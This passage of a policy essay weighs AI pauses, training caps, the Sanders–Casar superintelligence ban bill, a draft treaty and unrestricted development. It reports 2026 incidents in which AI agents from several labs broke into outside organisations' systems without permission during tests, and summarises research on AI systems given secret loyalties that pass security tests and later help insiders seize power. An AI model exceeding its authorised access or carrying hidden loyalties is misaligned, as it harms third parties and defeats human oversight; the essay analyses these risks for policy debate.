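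A jump could therefore come while the rule is still in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreed pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the country behind breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is still paused. If it waits two years, it needs less than six months, because both countries have kept adding chips. The leader then has less than half as long to notice and respond. These figures come from an invented scenario, but they show why inspections that are adequate at the start of a pause may not be later.

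### Nora Belrose's case against a pause

In the 2023 debate that *Pause For Thought* summarises, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known argument that a pause would backfire in this way. She argued mainly against the pauses she thought governments would adopt, which would leave out some countries and not cover hardware.

Belrose calculated that if chips kept improving at the rate of 2006 to 2021, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the pause ended suddenly, developers would gain all that extra computing power at once, and AI might then advance too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden advances like this. Without them, each model would be only modestly more capable than the last, and researchers could use well-tested older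 models to help check it. A government could lift the pause gradually, but she doubted it would, because rivals abroad would be catching up.

By her own figures, chip progress amounts to less than a doubling in two years, so chips alone are a small problem in a short pause. A large overhang after such a pause has to come mostly from better methods and bigger budgets.

Belrose also thought a pause would make safety research worse. Researchers learn by trying out ideas on real models, and a pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4 and weaker systems. She believed developers could already control GPT-4 fairly well, so researchers had little left to learn from it. She argued that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their theories were mostly unhelpful and sometimes misleading.

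This part of Belrose's case is weaker now than in 2023. A pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models, and they could spend a long time working out why some of these models broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. Gan notes that Amodei credits current models with making safety research much more productive. But that also supports her general point, because if better models have helped this much, the next ones may help more.

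Some researchers expect less from such experiments. Reed reports one safety researcher's view that tests on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence from below. If so, theory is more valuable than Belrose allowed, and researchers could keep working on it during a pause.

### Would developers really catch up?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme answers. Once a limit ends, developers might catch up completely, reaching the level they would have reached without it. Or they might resume at their old pace, so that a two-year pause delays everything by two years. They would probably catch up only partially, because a company learns from each large run how to do the next one, and successful models bring in money, data and staff. A developer that had never trained a model at 10²⁷ FLOP would probably waste some of its compute at 10²⁸.

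*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay, adds that progress in chips and methods would slow too. If developers couldn't train larger models, they would buy fewer chips, investors would put less into new factories, and fewer people would enter the field. One reader disagreed and estimated that a three-year pause would leave a 4,096-fold overhang, or about 32,000-fold if budgets kept doubling. The larger figure implies 32-fold growth each year, faster than the highest rates given above. The reader's stronger objection was that people would still want chips to run existing models.

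How far demand for chips would fall depends on what the rule stops. Tom's Hardware estimates that about two thirds of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, so halting all of that could hurt chipmakers badly. Limiting only large training runs would reduce demand much less. The final runs behind OpenAI's released models used only about a tenth of its research compute in 2024, and the company could have kept using the rest. Companies might also need more chips to serve customers, since the researcher in Reed's account expects society to spend years learning to use the models it already has. The reply about falling investment is therefore weakest for the narrow limits that are easiest to pass.

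The length of the pause also matters. A six-month pause would hardly change chipmakers' plans. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests that over five years, weaker demand could slow hardware improvement, because manufacturers learn by producing in large volumes.

The history of other technologies provides little evidence for a sudden jump. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) reports a search through several hundred graphs of technical progress for a case where progress stopped for outside reasons and then caught up quickly. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years, though they did not quite return to the old trend.

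Examples are lacking partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, and a year later they replaced the halt with strict guidelines. This pattern makes a sudden release less likely, but it is little evidence of what would follow one. AI may also be unusually prone to overhang, because a company with enough money can put new chips to use much faster than a carmaker can design a car around a new engine.

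### More time or smoother progress?

Even if developers did catch up, a pause could be worthwhile. One reader told Belrose that she had underestimated how much the total time before dangerous AI arrives matters, and that a small overhang was worth accepting for a moderate delay. Carlsmith makes the related point that if AI systems did the safety research, they would work faster than people, but how long they had would still matter.

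A jump adds danger in itself only if moving faster makes each step riskier. Suppose AI development has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The total risk is about 10%, however quickly developers take the steps. If hurrying doubles the risk of each step, the total rises to about 18%.

Gan's paper on risk ceilings models a scenario in which rushing ahead with no pause has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Each advance adds some of the danger, and so does each month that a dangerous model is in use. Suppose researchers learn nothing during a one-year pause. A pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress, when models are fairly safe, still lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, because developers have more chips afterwards and get through the dangerous levels faster. After about the thirteenth month, a pause raises the risk, because the world spends the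 year with a dangerous model in use.

This result is nearly the opposite of Belrose's argument, and it depends on assuming that a faster advance is no riskier per step. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add risk if the danger rises more than in proportion to speed. In this model, how people use the time matters much more. Using the freed chips for safety research during a pause lowers the risk by 21 to 68 points, depending on how that research is assumed to work. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so these numbers show which assumptions matter but aren't forecasts.

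Overhang also does no harm if developers never get to use it. One critic of Belrose suggested capping training runs just below the level of human-like AI and leaving the cap in place. Developers would then reach human-like AI through better methods, within the cap. This would avoid a sudden jump at the end, but it would not prevent human-like AI from being built.

### A slowdown or a halt?

A rising cap lets developers use some of the new hardware each year, so less unused hardware accumulates. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for this over a halt, on the grounds that safety work is most valuable in a "critical window", when models are advanced enough for researchers to learn about the danger from them but not yet very dangerous. A short pause before the window does not lengthen it, and may shorten it if developers then race to catch up.

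To see the difference in the earlier example, suppose the window opens when effective compute reaches 10 times today's level and closes at 50 times. For the table, suppose also that progress in chips and methods never slows and that developers catch up immediately when a rule ends.

| Rule | Window opens | Window closes | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 14 | Month 23 | About 10 months |
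| Cap at today's largest run, lifted after two years | Month 24 | Month 24 | None |
| The same cap, never lifted | Month 25 | Month 43 | About 18 months |
| Cap that doubles every year, never lifted | Month 15 | Month 26 | About 11 months |
| One-year halt, starting when the window opens | Month 14 | Month 26 | 12 months |

The same cap can nearly double the time spent in the window or eliminate it, depending on when the cap ends. The halt does fairly well here because it starts just as the window opens, though researchers would spend the whole year with models from the bottom of the window. In practice, nobody would know when the window had opened.

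After the security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, people argued online about whether to slow AI development or halt it. One writer wanted to stretch the progress of 2025 over five to ten years, starting as soon as possible. Researchers would keep getting somewhat better models to study, and nobody would have to decide when to stop or restart. A critic answered that the right speed is as hard to choose as the right time to stop or restart, and that a government can't easily tell whether it is safe to continue during a slowdown either. The critic also argued that a halt is simpler to write into law and enforce, and that the government could lift it gradually if researchers turned out to need better models, but admitted that few people had worked out what a slowdown would involve. Another reader suggested combining the two by halting after each advance until scientists understood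 the models they had.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, also proposes using both. The group, which forecasts AI development, sees a complete halt as a stopgap while officials prepare something better. Companies might then have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. The group concedes that a constant limit like this gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is worth less. It would rather slow companies according to the risk they pose, if outside assessors could judge that reliably. For an international slowdown, it has proposed a schedule of perhaps a decade instead of a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

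A halt is still better in some cases. If a small gain in capability could make AI suddenly dangerous, with no warning signs, developers would reach that point under a slowly rising cap just as they would under a fast-rising one. A halt may also be the only way to get enough time if the preparations would take many years.

### When a training limit is worse than none

The worst case in the table is a cap that ends abruptly, shortly before the most useful period for safety research. Such a cap is worse than no cap only if chips and methods kept improving, developers can use the improvements within months, and the time lost during that period matters more than the time gained before it (about ten months each in the table). The last condition is the hardest to establish. It is most plausible if researchers made little use of the delay, or if each step becomes much more dangerous when developers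 hurry.

Companies might also be closer together in capability when the rule ended. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports his warning that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the threshold, ready to race. A company that had been a year ahead would have lost a lead it might have used to be cautious.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this danger when they write the rule. According to AI Impacts, a cap could end suddenly if it has a fixed expiry date, if a court strikes it down, or if a foreign breakthrough frightens the government into repealing it. The group advises deciding in advance what will replace the cap, such as a ceiling that rises gradually or safety tests for every large run. A replacement written into the original law would take effect automatically on the expiry date, but it would not survive a repeal or a court ruling against the whole law.

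## Would a full ban avoid these problems?

Partial rules do harm because they leave some developer, country or activity unrestricted, or lift the restriction when they end. A full ban would avoid this if everyone obeyed it and it stayed in force. But governments would have to write and enforce the ban, and they are also the developers most likely to ask for an exemption.

### An exemption for governments and armed forces

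Governments often allow themselves what they forbid to others. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military work, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while its other members promise not to acquire any. A defence ministry could argue that it needs frontier models to protect the country from states that ignore the ban. It could also say that it guards secrets better than companies do. RAND has doubts about companies' defences against state hackers, which gives that claim some support.

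Bostrom fears that such an exemption would move AI work from civilian to military hands. The government could take over the chips and researchers that the ban had made idle and continue the work in secret. Outsiders know about the July attack on Hugging Face because the companies involved published accounts of it. A similar failure in a classified programme could be kept secret. The programme would also have no civilian competitor, so its commanders would control the only frontier models in the country.

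Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how people could use such control to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. A coup today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI would weaken this protection in several ways:

- A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
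- Someone inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they pass security tests but later help that person take over.
- A few insiders could have sole use of systems far better than people at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

A plot that needs fewer people is more likely to stay secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is less than 2%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90%.

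Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems among several groups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers. A ban with a military exemption would make these measures much harder, because no independent supplier could build a frontier model and few auditors would have the necessary security clearance. Such a ban could concentrate power more than either alternative, since several companies and governments would probably have these systems if there were no restriction, and nobody would have them under a full ban that held.

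The exemption would also weaken the ban abroad. Foreign governments would know that a secret programme was legal but not how far it had progressed, so they would have good reason to start their own.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a 2023 article in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He expects a superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, no matter who builds it. He considered an exception only for systems trained solely to solve problems in biology, and he would have dropped it if it complicated the ban. People who think a superintelligence would obey its owners have a different reason to oppose exempting governments and militaries, because the exemption would put generals or a head of state in control of it.

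### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it is unlikely to pass in a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced development. It counts a system as superintelligent if the system either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

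The sponsors changed the first definition before they introduced the bill. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. Suppose a regulator tests a system on 100 tasks, and it equals people at 60 and beats them at 30. The earlier wording would probably ban the system, but the later wording would not, because the system beats people at fewer than half the tasks.

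Both definitions describe a finished system, and by the time one exists it may be too late to stop it. Nobody can safely test whether an AI system could disempower humanity, and inspectors might be unable to switch off one that could. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill relies on its other provisions to prevent one from being built.

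The most concrete of these is the pause, which would immediately halt work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

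Much would depend on how strictly officials read that list. Existing chatbots can write convincing falsehoods, so a literal ban on any system able to deceive people could outlaw many of them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, however, says the bill would not automatically prohibit existing chatbots. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

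The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, and could order a developer to disconnect one from the internet or disable it. People who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. Even a developer with $50 billion in revenue, which could ignore the fines in state laws on frontier models, could not ignore the threat of being dissolved.

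The bill is still partial in several ways. Its prohibition applies to any "person or entity", but the press release doesn't mention the armed forces or intelligence agencies. American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, as the Supreme Court did in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" might cover federal agencies, but a ban meant to include them should name them. The sponsors compare the bill's prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but that law restrains private citizens while the government keeps thousands of warheads.

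Foreign developers could also continue their work until other countries agreed to similar bans. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement.

Even inside the United States, the pause would last only until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the pause could rush out weak rules to end it, while a Senate that refused to confirm the department's leaders might prolong it for years. After the pause, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The bill would create a licensing system for AI below the level of superintelligence, and this would favour incumbents.

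### The 2025 draft treaty

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues binds states, which makes it harder for a government to exempt its own laboratories. Like the bill, it defines superintelligence by what such a system could do, but its main prohibition applies long before anyone builds one. Its limit on new training runs, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a tenth of the bill's threshold. The treaty also limits further training of existing models, because otherwise a developer could keep improving a large model finished before the treaty took effect.

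To make compliance easier to check, the draft would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips and keep it at a declared site, where inspectors could check its use. At a quarter of peak speed, 16 of these chips would take about a month to complete a run of 10²² FLOP, the level at which supervision begins, and nearly eight years for one of 10²⁴. Someone who linked 100 secret clusters of this size could in theory finish the larger run in about a month, though slow connections between the sites would leave the chips idle much of the time.

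The treaty would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. Better ways of training a model across scattered computers might do both. Research is harder to track than chips. To enforce the ban, governments would have to watch researchers as well as machines, using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Inspectors can't be sure of finding a small team that works on paper and tests its ideas on a few chips.

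The military problem would remain even though the treaty binds states. Existing models would still be legal, so armed forces could keep running data centres full of AI chips. Governments would be least willing to admit foreign inspectors to these sites, and nobody outside could tell whether they were being used to train a new model. Countries that refused to join would be another gap, at least until the coalition's sanctions or stronger measures worked.

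Scher and colleagues believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it now. But they admit that new methods could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### The benefits a successful ban would delay

A ban that works also stops AI that would have done good. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It assumes that people alive now would otherwise live another 40 years on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life when

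(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the assumed medical progress. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would fall to 33%.

A temporary ban would result in far fewer lost years of life than a permanent one. In the same model, extended to a ten-year ban with a constant yearly risk of death, about 22% of people alive now would die before the ban ended. If an immediate launch carried a 30% risk of killing everyone, the ban would lengthen the average life only if researchers used the ten years to reduce that risk below about 11%. If the risk from an immediate launch were below about 21%, even a ban that eliminated it would take away more years of life than it saved.

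In Bostrom's models of delay, the best wait is usually less than ten years. Longer waits make sense when the starting risk is very high and safety research advances slowly. Never launching is best in the extreme case where the danger is very great and research hardly reduces it.

These results would change for someone who also cares about future generations and would accept a much longer ban to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly. They also depend on the guess that superintelligence would quickly cure ageing. The existing models and narrow medical systems that the bill and the treaty would allow might still provide part of the benefit.

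### The power of the enforcers

A company can slow its own AI development without controlling anyone else, but a full ban has to control every developer. Carlsmith argues that this need for control pushes collective restraint towards concentrated power. He doubts that creating a body like a world government to restrain countries would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the danger from misaligned AI.

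The power enforcers gain depends partly on what research the ban allows. If nobody may build more advanced models, inspectors can enter data centres and question researchers, but they have no superhuman AI. Carlsmith thinks such a complete shutdown neglects the safety research it is supposed to buy time for. Some of that research needs advanced models. If the ban lets a single international laboratory build them, its directors get the sole access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. A ban that allows this research may therefore concentrate power more.

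Enforcement also gets harder as methods improve. At the yearly rate used earlier, a cap would have to fall about 59,000-fold in ten years to keep capability constant. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would end at about 2 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 chip could perform in less than a day. At the slowest rate of progress in Ho and colleagues' range, the same chip would need about four months to reach the final cap.

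Yudkowsky accepted in 2023 that the cap on compute would have to come down over the years. A ban that stopped most research would slow progress, so the cap might not have to fall as far. But the ban's supporters would then rely on controlling research, which is more intrusive than inspecting large data centres. The longer the ban lasted, the more ordinary scientists and computer owners it would affect.

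### Would it ever end?

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), warned that a pause could last far longer than its supporters intended. He contrasted moratoria that ended quickly with others that became lasting bans. The 1974 halt to DNA experiments was one that ended quickly. Another began in 2014, when the American government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It lifted the funding pause three years later, after setting up a review process.

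Other moratoria have lasted past their original deadlines. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and parliament has extended it repeatedly. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling and planned to review the decision by 1990, but the suspension is still in force.

Officials ended the two research moratoria after agreeing on rules for doing the work more safely, but nobody has comparable rules for superintelligence. Public fear could keep a ban in place too long, but pressure from AI companies and their investors could just as easily end it too early. They have far more money at stake than the DNA researchers of 1974 did, so they would press much harder to have the ban lifted.

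Sanders and Casar's bill would make its ban on superintelligence permanent, so only a later Congress could lift it. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. People who agree with them need a ban that lasts but can eventually be lifted. Whoever decides when to lift it will have the same reason to delay as a licensing regulator.

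### When someone breaks the ban

A ban is most dangerous when it stops everyone except the people least willing to cooperate. Those people would face no competition from more careful developers and could not ask outside experts for help without revealing their work. In the invented example with two developers, a ban was better than no rule only if it failed less than about 53% of the time.

The Biological Weapons Convention failed in this way in the 1970s. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspectors, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

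The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Carlsmith names as a precedent for restraining AI, has inspectors. By 2023 they had confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Yet investigators found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. Inspection seems to make cheating harder and less common without eliminating it. Some cheating would be more dangerous with superintelligence than with chemical weapons, because a single successful violation might be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

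Supporters of a ban reply that advanced AI would be much harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, because it needs chips from a few manufacturers. That depends on how large a training run the cheater needs. A thousand H100 chips, about one in every 20,000 of the world's frontier AI chips, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in nearly seven weeks, and inspectors would probably miss some hidden clusters of that size. But a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 125,000 of these chips for a year and draw well over 100 megawatts, so the site would be difficult to conceal. The treaty's low cap leaves a margin between the smallest illegal run and one that might produce a superintelligence, though better methods would gradually shrink that margin.

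Someone violating the ban could also avoid the largest training run by stealing an existing model and improving it. Whoever enforces the ban would therefore have to keep the files of existing models secure for as long as it lasted. This is no longer possible for open-weight models, because their files are already public.

Countries that joined a ban would still have to stop any violation they discovered. Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium. This threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. The ban's members might therefore do nothing, and other states that expected this would have less reason to obey.

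Carlsmith argues that objections like these must be weighed against the scale of the danger. He writes that if humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by restraining AI, people who oppose any such restraint are in effect saying "then our plan is to die". He thinks an unprecedented danger could justify unprecedented international efforts, and that even limited or temporary success could help. He would therefore prepare the means to stop AI development before anyone knows whether stopping is necessary.

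Carlsmith says that supporters of a ban should be prepared to find that a particular ban's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, even while some danger from misaligned AI remains. His argument is strongest against people who would refuse to stop AI development under any circumstances. It doesn't settle whether a badly enforced treaty would be better than continuing development under supervision.

### Which harms go and which grow

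The table applies these arguments to the harms of partial restrictions.

| Harm | Ban that binds everyone and holds | Ban that exempts the armed forces | Ban that someone secretly breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Owners of existing models keep their lead, but nobody can build a stronger one | Military contractors gain a lasting advantage | The cheat may overtake everyone |
| Displacement | None | Work moves into secret state programmes | Work moves to the least cooperative |
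| Weaker safety work by suppliers | Possible only for products that remain legal | The same | The same |
| Sudden jump | None while the ban lasts | Civilians may see one if the military releases its models | Possible, with little warning |
| Concentrated power | Inspectors gain power, but nobody has a superintelligence | Greatest risk within one country | Depends on who breaks the ban and whether they can control what they build |
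| Lost benefits | Largest | Large for civilians | Large until the ban collapses |

A full ban prevents a sudden jump only if it lasts. If companies kept adding chips to run existing models, and the largest clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, a ban that collapsed after five years would release nearly 100 times today's computing power at once. A treaty that also slowed research into better methods would make the jump smaller but would not reduce the stock of chips. A long ban that suddenly failed could therefore leave a larger overhang than the two-year caps discussed earlier.

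An effective full ban would end displacement and the race between rivals, because no developer could gain by continuing while others stopped. But it would also sacrifice more of AI's benefits and give enforcers more power than partial restrictions would, and better enforcement would reduce neither problem. Exempting militaries would leave most of these problems in place, since civilians would still lose the benefits and governments would still need inspectors, and it would let the most secretive developers continue the dangerous work.

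## Would leaving AI development unrestricted avoid them?

Without laws on AI development, there would be no inspectors to abuse their powers, no military exemption and no legal delay to useful models. People who favour this option also argue that competition spreads power among developers, that lawsuits and lost sales punish companies for unsafe products, and that wide access to AI helps defenders.

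Product liability, antitrust and other general law would still apply, and can discourage caution as well as carelessness. In September 2026 four users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). If the users win, companies will find it harder to slow down together.

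### The case for no restriction

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made an early version of the argument in 2023. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee that for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on a guarantee must therefore limit the public to a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while employees of the licensed companies still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, those employees would have an enormous advantage, and outsiders would try to buy, bribe or steal their way in. Howard added that the board issuing the licences might become the most powerful group in the world.

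Howard would rather punish harmful uses. He supports the EU's rules on high-risk applications and would make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. These rules apply to the use of AI, so a country could adopt them without restricting development. He also wants the most powerful models to be open, so that far more people can look for threats and build defences.

In a recent essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue that governments should invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, instead of trying to keep people from getting dangerous capabilities. Nuclear controls work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they write, and adversaries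 can match frontier models within months. To delay them longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to companies' own models, and perhaps what researchers may publish.

Advanced chips are a bottleneck too, but mainly for whoever wants to train the largest models first. Limited access to chips does little to stop someone from copying a finished model or reaching the same capability later with better methods.

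The two arguments rest on nearly opposite assumptions. In a 2025 essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic interventions will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Howard thinks licensing would do only modest damage in that case, and that licensing is most dangerous if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. Someone persuaded by both essays still has to decide which future is more likely.

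### Does competition disperse power?

AI development is expensive enough to exclude almost everyone. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million in 2023. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs more than $2 billion. PJ Media (2026), a conservative opinion site that fears regulation will entrench the leading AI companies, puts the industry's capital spending at about $450 billion in 2025 and between $700 billion and $870 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware counted about $725 billion in the 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These four companies account for most of the spending, although the two counts may define it differently and the companies also build data centres for other purposes. Revenue shares are harder to compare because Google and Meta earn most of their income from other products.

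The same large companies also have stakes in the smaller ones. *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety* (Goble, 2026) summarises a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission inquiry into the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The commission found more than $20 billion of investment, along with discounted computing, access to business information and some exclusive rights. It said the partnerships could make computing power and engineers harder for others to get, but it didn't call them illegal. All three partnerships began before any American law on frontier models took effect.

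First place, however, changes quickly. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead, and the median time they held it was about seven weeks.

A new leading model often comes from the company that was already ahead, though. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI held first place from August 2025 to June 2026 except for about three weeks, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. Some of the gaps were too small to mean much. In June, OpenAI's best model was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's, well within the margin of error.

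The number of strong developers is better evidence of competition. The table gives the scores of leading models that nine of them had released by June 2026.

| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 |
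| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

The last two models scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months before them. A separate comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that every model that took the lead was American. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models an individual can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, which makes it hard for a company to profit for long from any fixed level of capability.

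Customers who want a capable model therefore have plenty of choice, and a new rule could reduce it. David Bellamy, of a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that its model was about six months behind the leaders, and that whoever had the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze began would dominate the market. But a wealthy state backs the institute, so its progress is weak evidence that an ordinary start-up could do the same.

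Besides prices and choice, it matters who controls the chips, who has the customers, and what a company can do with unreleased models, none of which test scores measure. The division that Howard feared, with the full model inside a few companies and a restricted service for everyone else, already existed in 2023. OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameters secret even though no licensing law required it. Open-weight developers have since narrowed that gap, also without a law.

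Howard concedes that markets concentrate power too. Companies with the best models can use them to build better ones, and companies with the most users get the most data. If AI comes to do most AI research, a two-month lead might grow instead of disappearing, and the record since 2023 would be a poor guide to what happens next.

Antitrust law could restrain a company that abused such a lead, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, and the court didn't order it to share data with rivals until 2025. The leading AI model changed seventeen times in a shorter period.

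### Why competing developers may test too little

Suppose each of five developers could test its next model for another month, lowering its chance of a serious accident by ten percentage points. An accident at any one of them would cost each of them $1 billion, because customers would trust AI less. By waiting alone, a developer would lose $200 million in sales, mostly to rivals, but avoid an expected loss of only $100 million. It would therefore release its model without the extra testing.

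If all five waited, the delay might cost each only $50 million and each would avoid an expected loss of $500 million, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

Liability can make it worthwhile for a developer to wait even if its rivals don't. If the developer also had to pay $5 billion to the people harmed by its own accident, waiting would save it an expected $600 million and cost it $200 million. But this works only if victims can find out who harmed them, prove it in court and collect the money.

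Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, relies on liability in this way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) reports his view that existing laws are enough, that companies are free to hold back an unsafe product, and that they would face enormous civil and perhaps criminal liability for releasing one. Nvidia makes most of its money selling chips to these companies, so a slowdown would cost it a great deal.

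Howard expects less of liability. He writes that the maker of a general-purpose tool does not normally get in trouble when someone else misuses it, unless the maker was negligent. Under that rule, a developer whose customer used its model to attack a hospital might owe nothing, and would have little financial reason to pay for testing that could have prevented the attack. He and Huang would probably agree about liability when a company's own agents do the damage.

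### The incidents of 2026

That happened at several companies in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their agents had got into other organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had done the same to three companies, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'*. Google said the model had stopped once it identified the systems as real.

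The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which argues for slowing down, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are working with outside researchers to look into tens of thousands of cases where a model behaved in a way an outside evaluator would find problematic. The category is very broad, and the number doesn't show how many incidents were serious.

These cases weaken Howard's premise that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. In 2026 the harm came from the developers' own tests. A law on use could cover such tests, but it would then regulate part of development.

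These incidents also show that customers can't always punish a company for harm. Hugging Face had not bought the agents that attacked it, so it could not retaliate by changing supplier. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Google's incident took place in May, so Google's customers couldn't take it into account for about four months. Without a duty to report, a company can decide whether to disclose an incident.

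Afterwards, the companies changed some of their practices. OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their training for a few weeks, and both promised to admit outside evaluators. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes a plan to give these evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI also introduced a formal system for reporting publicly when its models behave in ways it did not intend.

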